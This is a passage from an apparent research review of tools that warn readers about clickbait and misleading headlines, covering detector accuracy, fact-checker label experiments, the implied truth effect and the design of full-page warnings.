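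A bare score probably encourages this behaviour because it raises a question that only the article can answer, as vague headlines do. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, pooled 8,977 headline experiments and found that making a headline more concrete raised clicks when the competing headlines were too vague and lowered them when those were already concrete. They didn't study warnings, but their result fits the idea that people click to fill a moderate gap in what they know, and "0.93" beside an ordinary headline leaves such a gap.

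### Two proposed remedies

Park and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the unwanted attention, but tested neither. One is to show why an article got a high score and how the algorithm works, so that readers don't have to open the article to find out.

BaitWatcher could already show readers where its network found a mismatch, though not why. An article's score is the score of its most suspicious paragraph, so the server can identify that paragraph and could display its first line in the tooltip. A reader who saw an invitation to a summer photo contest under a headline about a tram line would recognise a false alarm at once.

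Explanations can also attract interest. In an experiment with 200 people, *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (Lim and Perrault, 2024) found that generic automated warnings on political posts made people less inclined to comment on or share them, but no less inclined to like them. When the labels gave reasons, the effects became inconsistent, and Lim and Perrault suspect that some reasons encouraged people to engage with the post. Participants stated their intentions and did not choose what to read, so the study is only weak evidence about clicks.

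The second remedy is to show people plenty of high-scoring articles beforehand, so that they learn how the network generally performs. This could satisfy some of the curiosity in advance. But if the examples came from the very top of the ranking, where all 25 articles the researchers checked were incongruent, readers would learn to trust the tool's everyday scores far more than they should. A fair set of examples would contain mostly false alarms, which would make the tool unappealing to new users.

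### Later evidence on whether warnings attract clicks

Park and colleagues link the clicks made out of curiosity to earlier findings that labels can have adverse effects. One of the two studies they cite, *To label or not to label* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), offers little support for this link. In that experiment, labels marking an article's political stance could make fake news look more trustworthy, but credibility labels, which are closer to BaitWatcher's score, had a limited effect.

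Facebook is often cited as the real-world example of warnings that attract clicks. In 2017 it dropped the red "Disputed" flags it had placed beside false stories, and Axios' *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation* (2020) reported that it did so because the flags made more people click. Facebook's own announcement, *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles* (Lyons, 2017), gave different reasons. Lyons wrote that a strong image such as a red flag may entrench people's beliefs, and that showing related articles led to fewer shares than the flag did. Fortune (2017) did report one case of increased traffic, in which the editor of a small site, Newport Buzz, said visits to a flagged story rose sharply after conservative groups urged people to share it in protest. This is one editor's account of one story, and it describes defiance more than curiosity.

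By 2020 Facebook was citing a figure that suggested the opposite. Rosen (2020), in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, reported that people who saw its warning labels on COVID-19 posts did not go on to view the content 95% of the time. People scroll past most posts anyway, and Rosen does not report how often they would have opened these posts without a label, so the figure doesn't show whether the labels reduced clicks. If people would have opened 3% of the posts without a label, the labels increased clicks, and if they would have opened 20%, the labels prevented most of them.

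A better-designed experiment on Facebook found that people's reactions to a notice changed as they saw it more often. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) tested a notice that appeared when people tried to share a link about COVID-19. People who saw it cancelled about 46% of their shares. But among those who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth notice, levelling off at around the fifth. The notice was about sharing rather than clicking, and it appeared on all COVID-19 links, whether or not they were false. Still, BaitWatcher's participants were all in their first half hour of use, when people are probably most curious about a tool and most willing to follow it.

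Curiosity can outweigh a warning in other settings. For Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for seven days. Nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning, a notice that material may be distressing, viewed the content anyway and gave curiosity as the reason. But a trigger warning doesn't mean that the content is false or a waste of time, and the diaries can't show how many people would have looked without the warning.

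The most relevant work is Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026), in *Warning*, which explains when a useful warning will increase the behaviour it warns against. They argue that a warning draws attention to an option that is often rewarding, and that people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare bad outcomes. Their model predicts that a warning will backfire early if people would hardly have considered the option without it, and that the behaviour will become more common with experience if it seldom leads to a loss. An experiment on risky clicks supported both predictions, and two more extended them to other settings, including misinformation.

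The first prediction is fairly favorable to BaitWatcher. Its score appears only after a reader points at a headline, so the reader was probably already considering the story. A permanent red badge, by contrast, can draw attention to a story the reader would have scrolled past. The second prediction is less favorable. At a 1% base rate, a curious reader who opened ten flagged articles would typically find that nine were sound, and would learn that ignoring the warning does no harm.

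## Extensions that mark clickbait from the headline alone

BaitWatcher has to fetch an article before it can score the headline. Several other tools detect clickbait from the headline's wording alone, so they can't detect headlines that are incongruent with the article. An early example is Stop Clickbait, a Chrome extension from 2016.

### How a program recognises clickbait wording

*Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) compared 7,500 clickbait headlines from five sites, including BuzzFeed and Upworthy, with 7,500 ordinary headlines from Wikinews, a volunteer-written site with strict rules for headlines. The clickbait headlines were longer, averaging ten words against seven, but used shorter words. Nearly 22% contained a contraction such as "you'll", compared with 0.6% of the Wikinews headlines. Very common words such as "the" and "which" made up 45% of the words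 in the clickbait headlines and 18% in the Wikinews ones.

Stop Clickbait measures 14 features of each headline. The invented headline "You'll Never Guess Which Fruit Doctors Say You Should Stop Eating", for example, has eleven words, a contraction and an opening that probably matches the researchers' list of stock bait phrases. Another feature measures how typical the sentence's subject is of clickbait. If "you" were the subject of 6% of the clickbait headlines and 0.2% of the others, its value would be 30. "Court" or "earthquake" would give a value well below 1.

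A support vector machine then compares the headline's numbers, x, with those of training headlines that it has kept as reference points:

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here xᵢ holds the numbers for reference headline i, and yᵢ is +1 if that headline is clickbait and −1 otherwise. The exponential term measures similarity: it equals 1 if the two sets of numbers are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on γ. Training sets the weight αᵢ and the constant b. The program flags the headline if the total is above zero.

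With only two reference headlines, both of weight 1, and b = 0, the result is the similarity to the clickbait headline minus the similarity to the plain one. If those similarities were 0.8 and 0.1 for the fruit headline, the result would be 0.7, and the program would flag it. The calculation does not depend on which fruit it is or whether any doctor gave that advice.

In tests on the 15,000 headlines, the classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the fixed list of phrases in an older extension, Downworthy. When a page loads, Stop Clickbait sends the text of each link to a server and puts a green button beside the ones the classifier flags. Readers see the button before they click the link, and can press it to report a mistake or hide similar headlines in future.

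### BaitBuster, the LiT.RL browser and Deep Breath

*BaitBuster* (Rony, Hassan and Yousuf, 2017) uses a model that learns its features from text instead of relying on hand-picked ones. The model learns a vector for each word fragment, builds word vectors from the fragments, and averages the word vectors across the headline. A simple classifier then scores the average. Averaging loses word order, so "Minister Denies Claim That Aide Lied" and "Aide Denies Claim That Minister Lied" would get the same score.

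On Facebook, BaitBuster puts a red button reading "Potential Clickbait!" above each link it flags. Pressing the button opens a panel with the reasons for the flag and a short summary of the article, so a curious reader need not click the link. BaitBuster fetches the article to produce this panel, which also shows if the headline resembles the article less than an average non-clickbait headline does. Rony and colleagues argue that checking the headline alone is not enough, but BaitBuster uses only the headline to decide whether to show the button. A soberly worded headline that contradicts its article would get no button, so the reader would never see the comparison that might expose the contradiction.

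Rubin, Brogly and colleagues (2019), in *A News Verification Browser*, built a separate browser, named LiT.RL after their laboratory, instead of an extension. It colours the headlines on a news page red, orange or green before the reader clicks, based on patterns of vocabulary and grammar. The colours follow traffic lights, so green presumably means the opposite of what it means in Stop Clickbait. The clickbait detector was right on 94% of 5,670 test texts. Two other detectors check the articles themselves for satire and fabricated news. The fabricated-news detector was right on 71% of only 28 test texts (95% confidence interval about 53% to 85%).

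Deep Breath, an extension by Kydd and Shepherd (2023), warns readers only after the page opens, too late to affect the click. A small neural network scores the headline from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.5, the extension darkens the page, blocks scrolling, and makes the reader choose between a green button to leave, marked as recommended, and a faded red one to continue. The warning has five versions of increasing severity, with symbols ranging from a magnifying glass to police figures.

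The scale behind these warnings is misleading. The network was trained on headlines labeled "clickbait" or "non-clickbait", so a score of nine indicates high confidence that the wording is clickbait, but the warnings treat it as a sign of severe misinformation.

### Why 98.3% accuracy does not carry over to a news page

BaitBuster's model correctly classified 98.3% of headlines in an enlarged, 32,000-headline version of the Stop Clickbait data. Volunteers labelled the headlines, but the clickbait came mostly from viral sites and the plain headlines from outlets such as Wikinews, The New York Times and The Guardian, which cover different topics. In the original data, "bomb", "court" and "senate" were among the most common subjects of plain headlines, and "dog", "girls" and "mom" were among those of clickbait. So a program can score well partly by telling hard news from light entertainment,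 which doesn't help much with a sensational headline about a court case. For this reason, Rony and colleagues suspect that an earlier model only classified topics, and their own data have some of the same problem.

They also tested the model by cross-validation, training it on nine tenths of the headlines and testing it on the rest, then repeating this until every headline had been tested. So the test headlines came from the same publishers as the training headlines.

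Results were much worse in the Clickbait Challenge 2017, a contest that used Twitter posts from 27 US news outlets. Five crowd workers had rated each post on a four-point scale, so the data included many borderline cases. *Clickbait Identification using Neural Networks* (Thomas, 2017) describes an entry that finished sixth of 13, with an accuracy of 82.6% and an F1 of only 0.564. *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* (2017) reports that the larger labelled set had one clickbait post for every 3.1 others, so a program that never flagged anything would have been about 76% accurate.

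Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021), in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, ran 371 headlines through four detectors with reported accuracies of 90%, 93%, 93% and 96%. If those accuracies had held, the detectors would have made errors on at most 28% of the headlines between them, so all four would have agreed on at least 72%, but they agreed on only 47%. The sample was probably harder to classify than a normal news page because it had many headlines with typical clickbait features, such as questions and lists. But the detectors also seem to have learned different definitions of clickbait. The two that agreed most often were both trained on labels that people gave to individual headlines, while the other two were trained on data that gave everything from a publisher the same label.

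Deep Breath did worst. Its network classified about 85% of headlines correctly in training but only about 45% in evaluation, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Kydd and Shepherd suspect badly formatted data and wrong labels. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other teams exceeded 90% with the same dataset. The network or the test may also be at fault.

### Detection in 2026

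The newest extension of this type is ClickGuard (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026). It puts coloured badges beside headlines on search and news pages. If the reader opens an article, it shows a percentage score, the reasons for the score and a one- or two-sentence summary by a language model. The classifier combines 1,000 numbers from an OpenAI model, which represent the headline's meaning, with 15 measures of style, such as readability and the use of superlatives.

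ClickGuard's test set mixed the sorted headlines with posts from the Clickbait Challenge. It caught 1,785 of 1,993 clickbait headlines and wrongly flagged 150 of 2,007 others, for an F1 of 0.909. That is lower than BaitBuster's 98.3%, but the mix of headlines was harder, so it is a more believable guide to performance on the web. The sorted headlines are the easiest to classify. An unrelated detector with the same name, described in *ClickGuard* (Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026), was right on 96.9% of them and on 92.1% of a small set of social media posts.

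As with BaitWatcher, the share of ClickGuard's badges that would be correct depends on how much of a publisher's output is clickbait. Thomas cites an analysis of the 20 most prolific English-language news publishers on Twitter, whose share of clickbait ranged from 8% to 51%. If ClickGuard's error rates held, about 93% of its badges would be correct for the publisher with the most clickbait, but only about half for the one with the least.

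General-purpose language models did worse than ClickGuard's classifier in the same team's *Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored an F1 of 0.71 with instructions alone and 0.82 with a few examples in the prompt. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.84 with examples. Stronger models would probably do better, but the gain from a few examples suggests that part of the difficulty is learning what these datasets count as clickbait.

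### Clickbait wording and misleading headlines

Suppose a local paper runs the headline "You Won't Believe How Much Rain Fell Last Night" above a report of the wettest night on record, with the figure in the first line. A clickbait detector would almost certainly flag the headline, though it misleads nobody. The same paper also runs "Council Votes to Close City's Last Public Pool" above an article reporting that the council voted to commission a study on whether to close it. The detector would leave this headline unmarked because it is short and factual in tone, with a council as its subject, but a reader who saw only the headline would wrongly believe that the council had voted to close the pool.

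BaitBuster's own results show the same weakness on a large scale. Rony and colleagues applied the model to 1.67 million Facebook posts from 2014 to 2016. It classified 28.7% of posts from conspiracy sites as clickbait, hardly more than the 24.1% for the 25 most widely circulated US newspapers. Most posts from conspiracy sites would therefore appear without a warning. The model also classified 90% of posts from the music channel MTV as clickbait, so MTV's followers would see a red button on nearly all of its posts.

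Clickbait wording may not attract more clicks than plain wording. In the first of two experiments by Molina and colleagues, 149 people saw eight headlines each and pressed "read more" for those they would want to open. They did so for 56% of the plain headlines and 37% of those containing words like "should" or "must". No type of clickbait drew more clicks than the plain headlines. In the second experiment, 249 people each saw one of eight headlines for the same story about Iran's nuclear programme, and the wording made no detectable difference.

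The second experiment was small, with about 31 people per headline, and its plain version promised a "secret deal", which is fairly enticing in itself. In the same paper's Facebook data, by contrast, headlines with lists, "wh" words or words like "this" attracted more shares, comments and reactions than plain ones, according to the classifications of three of the four detectors. But those headlines were about different stories, so the subject may explain some of the gap.

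Readers also disagree about which clickbait they want to block. Chakraborty and colleagues asked twelve regular news readers to mark which of 200 clickbait headlines they would like to block. On average, two readers agreed on only 15% of the headlines that at least one of them had marked. The researchers concluded that blocking had to suit the individual reader, so Stop Clickbait learns from each person's choices.

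### What the tools gain by not reading the article

A detector that needs only the headline can check every headline on a front page as it loads. It doesn't have to download articles, so paywalls make no difference, and readers don't have to point at a headline to get a warning. The models can also be small. The LiT.RL browser and Deep Breath run entirely on the reader's computer, so unlike BaitWatcher, they don't send a server information about which headlines interested the reader.

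Newer detectors are slower. Kuntur, Ningrum and colleagues (2026), in *Clickbait detection*, needed 12,863 seconds to convert 40,000 headlines into numbers with OpenAI's model, or about a third of a second each. At that rate, a front page of 30 headlines would take about ten seconds, although a tool could process several headlines at once. ClickGuard sends links to its server in batches and stores earlier results in the browser.

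### Which tools readers have tried

Of the four older tools, only Stop Clickbait has published results from people using it. In April 2016, 37 people, some of them probably from the researchers' own circles, browsed with it as usual and reported its mistakes. From these reports, the researchers calculated an accuracy of 94%. All of its flags on BuzzFeed were correct, compared with 83% on The New York Times. The other figures for the two sites imply that about a fifth of the links on The New York Times were clickbait, compared with at least two fifths on BuzzFeed. Flags would be expected to be correct more often on the site with more clickbait.

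These figures probably make the extension look more accurate than it was, because a mistake counted only if someone noticed and reported it. Sixteen of the 37 also blocked more than ten headlines, and users judged 89% of the extension's later automatic blocks to be right. These results don't show whether people opened fewer clickbait articles or were better informed. Park and colleagues also note that the effects of the 2016 extension "were not evaluated".

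The papers on BaitBuster, the LiT.RL browser and ClickGuard report tests on data but none with users, and Kydd and Shepherd leave user testing to future work. Shrestha, Behfar and Al-Ameen (2024), in *It is Luring You to Click on the Link With False Advertising*, studied clickbait warnings with 770 people online. They criticise Stop Clickbait and similar tools for labelling posts without teaching readers anything. Their participants rated one mock post and two warnings about the harm clickbait can do, such as leading people to malicious websites. The participants didn't use any of these extensions, so the study can't show whether a coloured mark beside a headline changes what people open.

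## Fact-checkers' labels on headlines: the survey experiments

The published trials of BaitWatcher and Stop Clickbait had 14 and 37 users, respectively. Researchers have tested fact-check labels on many thousands of people, mostly in survey experiments with mock social media posts. A browser extension could show similar labels beside headlines on any site, so these experiments are good evidence of how much a clear and correct warning changes what people believe, but much weaker evidence about what people click on.

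### What participants see and do

The first experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) is typical. In the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans on Mechanical Turk each saw 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts, with a picture, an opening sentence and the name of the source. Twelve were true stories from mainstream outlets, and twelve were stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had found to be entirely made up. Half the headlines favoured Republicans and half favoured Democrats.

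The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all 24 headlines without labels or to see the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. After each headline, participants rated the accuracy of its claim on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". The six labelled headlines differed between participants, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same headline with and without the label.

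Other experiments test whether people would share the post, or use a blunter label. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021) used 36 headlines, with "true" and "false" tags that appeared just before, during or just after reading. A week later, participants rated the same headlines again without tags.

In these experiments, the researchers usually know which headlines are false and put warnings only on those. Every warning is therefore correct, compared with the roughly 8% estimated earlier for BaitWatcher at a 1% base rate. The results apply to a tool that never raises a false alarm, and no such tool exists.

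### Martel and Rand's 21 experiments

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 people in the United States. Ten measured belief in the headlines and eleven measured willingness to share them. The treatment groups saw labels on most of the false headlines, and the control groups saw no labels. Each person judged between 12 and 36 headlines, according to *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a brief on the research from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Sixteen of the experiments ran across eight recruitment platforms, so the result is unlikely to reflect the habits of one platform's regular participants.

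On average, labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These reductions are relative to the levels without labels. If people without labels believed 40 of every 100 false headlines, a 27.6% reduction would leave them believing 29, a drop of 11 percentage points. If they believed only 10, it would leave them believing about 7, a drop of 3 points. The starting level may well be low. In the 2017 experiment, false headlines without labels had an average rating of only 0.22 on a converted scale from 0 to 1.

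Martel and Rand were mainly interested in people who distrust fact-checkers. They first tested an eight-question measure of trust on 1,000 people and found that Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats. The gap was wider among people who knew more about news, thought more analytically and were better at using the web. In the experiments, labels reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9% and sharing of them by 16.7% even among the people with the least trust. In the example above, these people would believe 35 false headlines instead of 40.

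The evidence that trust in fact-checkers changes the effect of labels is stronger for belief than for sharing. Martel's 2023 thesis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, contains an earlier version of the analysis with 15,983 participants. Martel found that trust changed the effect of labels on belief, but found no evidence that it changed their effect on sharing.

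Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why people might follow labels from fact-checkers they distrust. Some people may trust fact-checkers' competence but not their choice of which stories to check, and some Republicans may profess distrust mainly out of party loyalty. A label may also prompt people to look harder at a headline and notice its other weaknesses. Or people may fear for their reputation, since sharing a story marked false is embarrassing. If reputation is a large part of the reason, labels will reduce clicks less than sharing, because people usually open articles in private.

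Rand is also a co-author of Pennycook's, and Meta and Google have funded some of Rand's other work, so results from other researchers are useful. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), "false" labels lowered false headlines' accuracy ratings by 0.58 points and their sharing ratings by 0.52 points.

Meta's own figures look more impressive, but they lack a comparison with people who saw no warning. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a page by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites Meta's report that at least 53% of European users who were about to share disinformation stopped when they saw a fact-checker's warning. Facebook's 95% figure for COVID-19 labels has the same limitation.

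### The implied truth effect

When some headlines carry warnings, readers may conclude that the others have passed a check. This is the implied truth effect, and Pennycook and colleagues show that it can result from perfectly sensible reasoning. Suppose a reader believes that a headline has a probability p of being true and that fact-checkers have examined a share c of all headlines. In the simplest case, the checkers never make mistakes and label only the false ones. If a headline has no label, the reader should now put its chance of being true at

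p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If a reader starts out thinking a headline has a 50% chance of being true, and fact-checkers label 30% of false headlines, the chance that an unlabelled headline is true is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 59%. The missing label raises the reader's estimate by nine points, even if nobody has checked that headline. If fact-checkers also labelled the true headlines they examined, a missing label would mean only that nobody had checked, and the reader's estimate would stay at 50%.

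The effect was small in the 2017 experiment, perhaps because the "Disputed" label was easy to miss or hard to interpret. Labelled false headlines averaged 0.187 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.220 for the same headlines in the control group. Unlabelled false headlines rose slightly to 0.229, and true ones rose from 0.530 to 0.542. When asked what the absence of a label meant, 21.5% of participants said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

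That experiment also produced no sign that warnings entrench people's beliefs, the danger Facebook mentioned when it dropped its red flags. The labels reduced belief in false headlines about twice as much when the headlines suited the participant's politics as when they didn't.

In their second experiment, in February 2019, the researchers recruited 1,568 people who said they would sometimes share political content, and asked them which of 32 headlines, half of them false, they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels. Another saw "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture for 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines, to test the remedy that the reasoning above suggests. The table gives the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

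| Type of headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became 6.4 percentage points more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps turned this increase into a decrease. It also lowered the share of participants who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, from 38.3% to 16.0%.

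With this remedy, people also became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp. It would also take a great deal of work. Most news is true, so fact-checkers who wanted to verify a useful share of it would spend much of their time confirming stories that nobody doubts.

Extensions like BaitWatcher use a model, so they can mark every headline on a page. But readers might treat a low incongruence score as a "TRUE" stamp, even on a false story such as the one about garlic and COVID-19.

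### When labels do more harm than good

Suppose 1,000 people read a feed of five true and five false headlines. The figures from the second experiment give the number of times they would consider sharing a false headline, depending on how many of the false headlines fact-checkers have labelled.

| False headlines labelled | Shares of false headlines | Change from a feed without labels |
|---|---|---|
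| No labelling at all | 1,490 | – |
| 1 of 5 | 1,609 | +119 |
| 2 of 5 | 1,408 | −82 |
| 3 of 5 | 1,207 | −283 |
| 4 of 5 | 1,006 | −484 |
| 5 of 5 | 805 | −685 |

If one of the five headlines is labelled, the readers share it 137 fewer times but share each of the other four 64 more times, so total sharing goes up. The two effects cancel out when fact-checkers label about 32% of false headlines. This agrees with Pennycook and colleagues' warning that labelling less than a third of fake news will increase its spread. For belief, the effects in the 2017 experiment were smaller and cancel out at about 21%.

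Labels look better when judged by the gap between shares of true and false headlines, the sharing equivalent of discernment. In the feed with one label, people share the true headlines 180 more times and the false ones 119 more times. By this measure, labels do harm only if fact-checkers cover fewer than about 14% of false headlines.

Actual coverage can be lower than any of these thresholds. In September 2026, Indicator, an outlet that covers online deception, reported that Instagram's crowdsourced notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Labels also arrive late. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 e-mail indicating that Facebook took over three days to attach its "Disputed" flag after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Until then, the story circulated without a warning beside others that had one.

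The same arithmetic implies that at 3% coverage people would share false headlines about a fifth more often than with no labels at all, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. The participants had read that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, so it made sense for them to treat a missing stamp as strong evidence that a headline was true. For someone who knows that fact-checkers reach only 3% of headlines, a missing stamp is very weak evidence, and the formula above would raise a starting belief of 50% to only 51%.

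By the same formula, labels raise average belief in false headlines only among readers who overestimate how many headlines fact-checkers examine. Suppose fact-checkers examine 10% of headlines, and a reader again starts by giving each headline a 50% chance of being true. A reader who knows the 10% figure gives unlabelled headlines a 53% chance and labelled ones no chance, so the average belief in false headlines falls to 47%. A reader who thinks fact-checkers examine half of all headlines gives unlabelled ones 67%, and the average rises to 60%. An extension could reduce this risk by showing how many of the headlines on the page it has information about.

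### Later tests of the effect

Later experiments have found that people draw similar inferences from labels on AI-generated content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people judged political posts. Labelling only some of the AI-generated images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found that when AI labels were present, false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images seemed more credible.

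The second result is more worrying for news readers. An AI label describes how a picture was made, but leaving it off seems to have made people more willing to believe the claim beside the picture. Neither study used fact-checkers' labels, so the results support the general mechanism more than the break-even figures above.

There is less evidence for marking true items. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) notes that most research on fact-checking concerns false claims, that few researchers have followed the effects on true ones over several weeks, and that the effects of corrections often fade within days or weeks. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) reports that warnings about fake news help briefly but that partisan bias returns with time. Most of the effects above come from ratings people gave while they could still see the label.

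### The 2026 synthesis

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, has pooled experiments on labels twice and was less favourable the second time. Its *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* (2023) drew on 43 experiments from 18 articles and described a growing scientific consensus in favour of content labels and corrective information. Its 2026 synthesis, on misinformation produced by generative AI, drew on 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the findings, *New Synthesis Report*, labels modestly reduced perceived credibility on average, but their effects were "highly variable", and IPIE advises against relying on them alone.

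In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, IPIE scientists Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) attribute the variation to the labels' design, wording, timing and source. They write that a badly made label can have no effect or even backfire. They found more consistent results for brief explanations that people read beforehand, for instance about how AI systems produce text and make mistakes. These lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

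This seems to conflict with Martel and Rand, who recommend labels with few reservations, because the two analyses pool different kinds of studies. Martel and Rand ran all 21 experiments themselves, on ordinary false headlines, with labels that gave a fact-checker's judgement and were always correct. IPIE combined work by many teams on text, images and video, with labels that marked content as AI-generated or potentially misleading.

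Readers who see an "AI-generated" label must still judge for themselves whether the claim is true, and they do so inconsistently. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), the labels did not make messages less persuasive. But in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

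Fact-check labels also vary in strength. "Disputed" lowered accuracy ratings by about 15% in the 2017 experiment, while the red "FALSE" stamp lowered willingness to share by 46% in 2019. Part of that difference must come from the different questions and participants, but Martel and Rand (2023) also concluded, in their review *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, that the effect's size depends on how a platform implements its labels and on the content they mark.

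Most of the extensions described so far are more like AI labels than fact-checks. A "Potential Clickbait!" button or a score of 0.91 describes the headline's wording or its fit with the article, and readers have to decide what that implies about the truth. The extensions' effects are therefore probably closer to IPIE's mixed results than to Martel and Rand's 27.6%, even before allowing for false alarms.

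### Looking, rating and choosing

Participants in these experiments have to look at every headline because a question follows each one. On a real page, people skim and can miss the labels. If readers noticed one label in four, and each noticed label reduced belief by 27.6%, the overall reduction would be about 7%. Missed labels may be one reason NewsGuard's ratings had so little effect in ordinary browsing.

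The question itself also helps labels look effective. Asking people to rate a headline's accuracy directly below a notice that the headline is false comes close to asking whether they have read the notice, so some participants may repeat the label's verdict without having changed their minds.

Measures of sharing are arguably more realistic. Pennycook and colleagues cite work in which the headlines that Mechanical Turk workers said they would share were also the ones that Twitter users shared most. This suggests that survey answers can indicate which headlines are popular, but it doesn't show that a label which lowers stated willingness to share by 25% would lower real sharing by the same amount.

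For a browser extension, the biggest gap in these experiments is that participants judged headlines but never chose which articles to open. Pennycook and colleagues leave the effect of warnings on click-through to future work. The questionnaires may even understate what a warning can do. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* required everyone to view all the headlines to test their memory later, and it suggests that a warning shown in advance might be much more powerful if people could use it to avoid the story altogether. But the curious readers in BaitWatcher's trial opened articles because of the warning. A questionnaire that asks only for ratings can't show which reaction is more common.

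## Badges, highlights and full-page warnings: which ones readers notice

Outside a questionnaire, readers have to notice a warning before it can change what they open. Computer security researchers faced this problem years earlier with warnings about phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) used designs and methods from that research to test warnings about news.

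### What browser security had already learned

Early phishing warnings were often small toolbar icons, which most people ignored. Kaiser and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which 79% of participants turned back at an interstitial (full-page) warning, but only 13% heeded a contextual one. All major browsers now use interstitials for serious threats. In a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, the warnings kept users away from malware and phishing sites about 75 to 90% of the time.

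In a model from security research, a warning works only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it, cares enough to act, and then acts. A bigger icon helps users notice the warning but doesn't persuade someone who saw it and didn't believe it.

Readers have less reason to obey a warning about misleading news than one about malware. Ignoring a malware warning can do permanent damage to the reader, whereas a misleading article mostly harms society at large, and the reader can still correct a false belief later. Seven of the 40 students in Kaiser and colleagues' first study said that disinformation was not a serious threat, or was less harmful than malware.

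### Forty students and a search engine

Each student played an academic researcher who had to find four facts through Google, such as the political party of Taiwan's premier. Students got the names of two websites for each fact and started with the first, but could switch at any time. For two of the four facts, a browser extension added a disinformation warning to one of the sites.

Half the students saw a contextual warning, which was a line of bold text and a red icon beside the search result. After clicking, the other half saw a red page adapted from Google Chrome's malware warning. They could press "Back to safety", or press "Learn more" and then continue.

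| | Contextual warning | Interstitial warning |
|---|---|---|
| Students who noticed it | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Students who understood that it concerned disinformation | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Warnings after which the student continued to the flagged site | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Warnings after which the student visited the other site | 11 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The contextual warning failed mainly because students didn't take it in. Nine of the 16 who noticed it saw the icon but not the text. The 13 students who were unaware of having seen a disinformation warning clicked through every time, accounting for 26 of the 33 clicks. The other seven clicked through seven times out of 14, which is close to the rate for the red page, but seven people are far too few for a firm comparison.

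All 20 students noticed the red full-page warning, but seven took it for a warning about a virus or some other harm and quickly went back without reading it. One student realised that it was about disinformation rather than malware, and so went back to try to reach the site. A clearer warning might therefore stop fewer people.

Kaiser and colleagues found some evidence that understanding the warning made students more likely to visit the other site. Students did so in 21 of the 38 cases where they understood the warning and 13 of the 42 where they didn't. But 24 of those 38 cases involved the red page, compared with 16 of the 42, so the type of warning may explain the difference.

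### Does a full-page warning inform people or just get in the way?

The second study tested eight full-page designs on 238 Mechanical Turk workers, who looked up four facts in a simulated search engine. For two of the facts, a warning appeared the first time they clicked on a result that contained the answer. Four designs explained the problem in black text on white. The other four used white text on red with a skull or a policeman, and the bluntest read only "WARNING: This website is dangerous."

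Participants visited another source in 86% of the rounds with a warning and 19% of those without. Nearly all the visits after a warning were needed to finish the task, so they don't show that the warnings made people check their facts. Participants clicked through only 16% of the warnings. The other 84% of the time, they turned back without an answer and had to open another result. On a news portal, a reader who turns back doesn't need to find another source and can read about something else.

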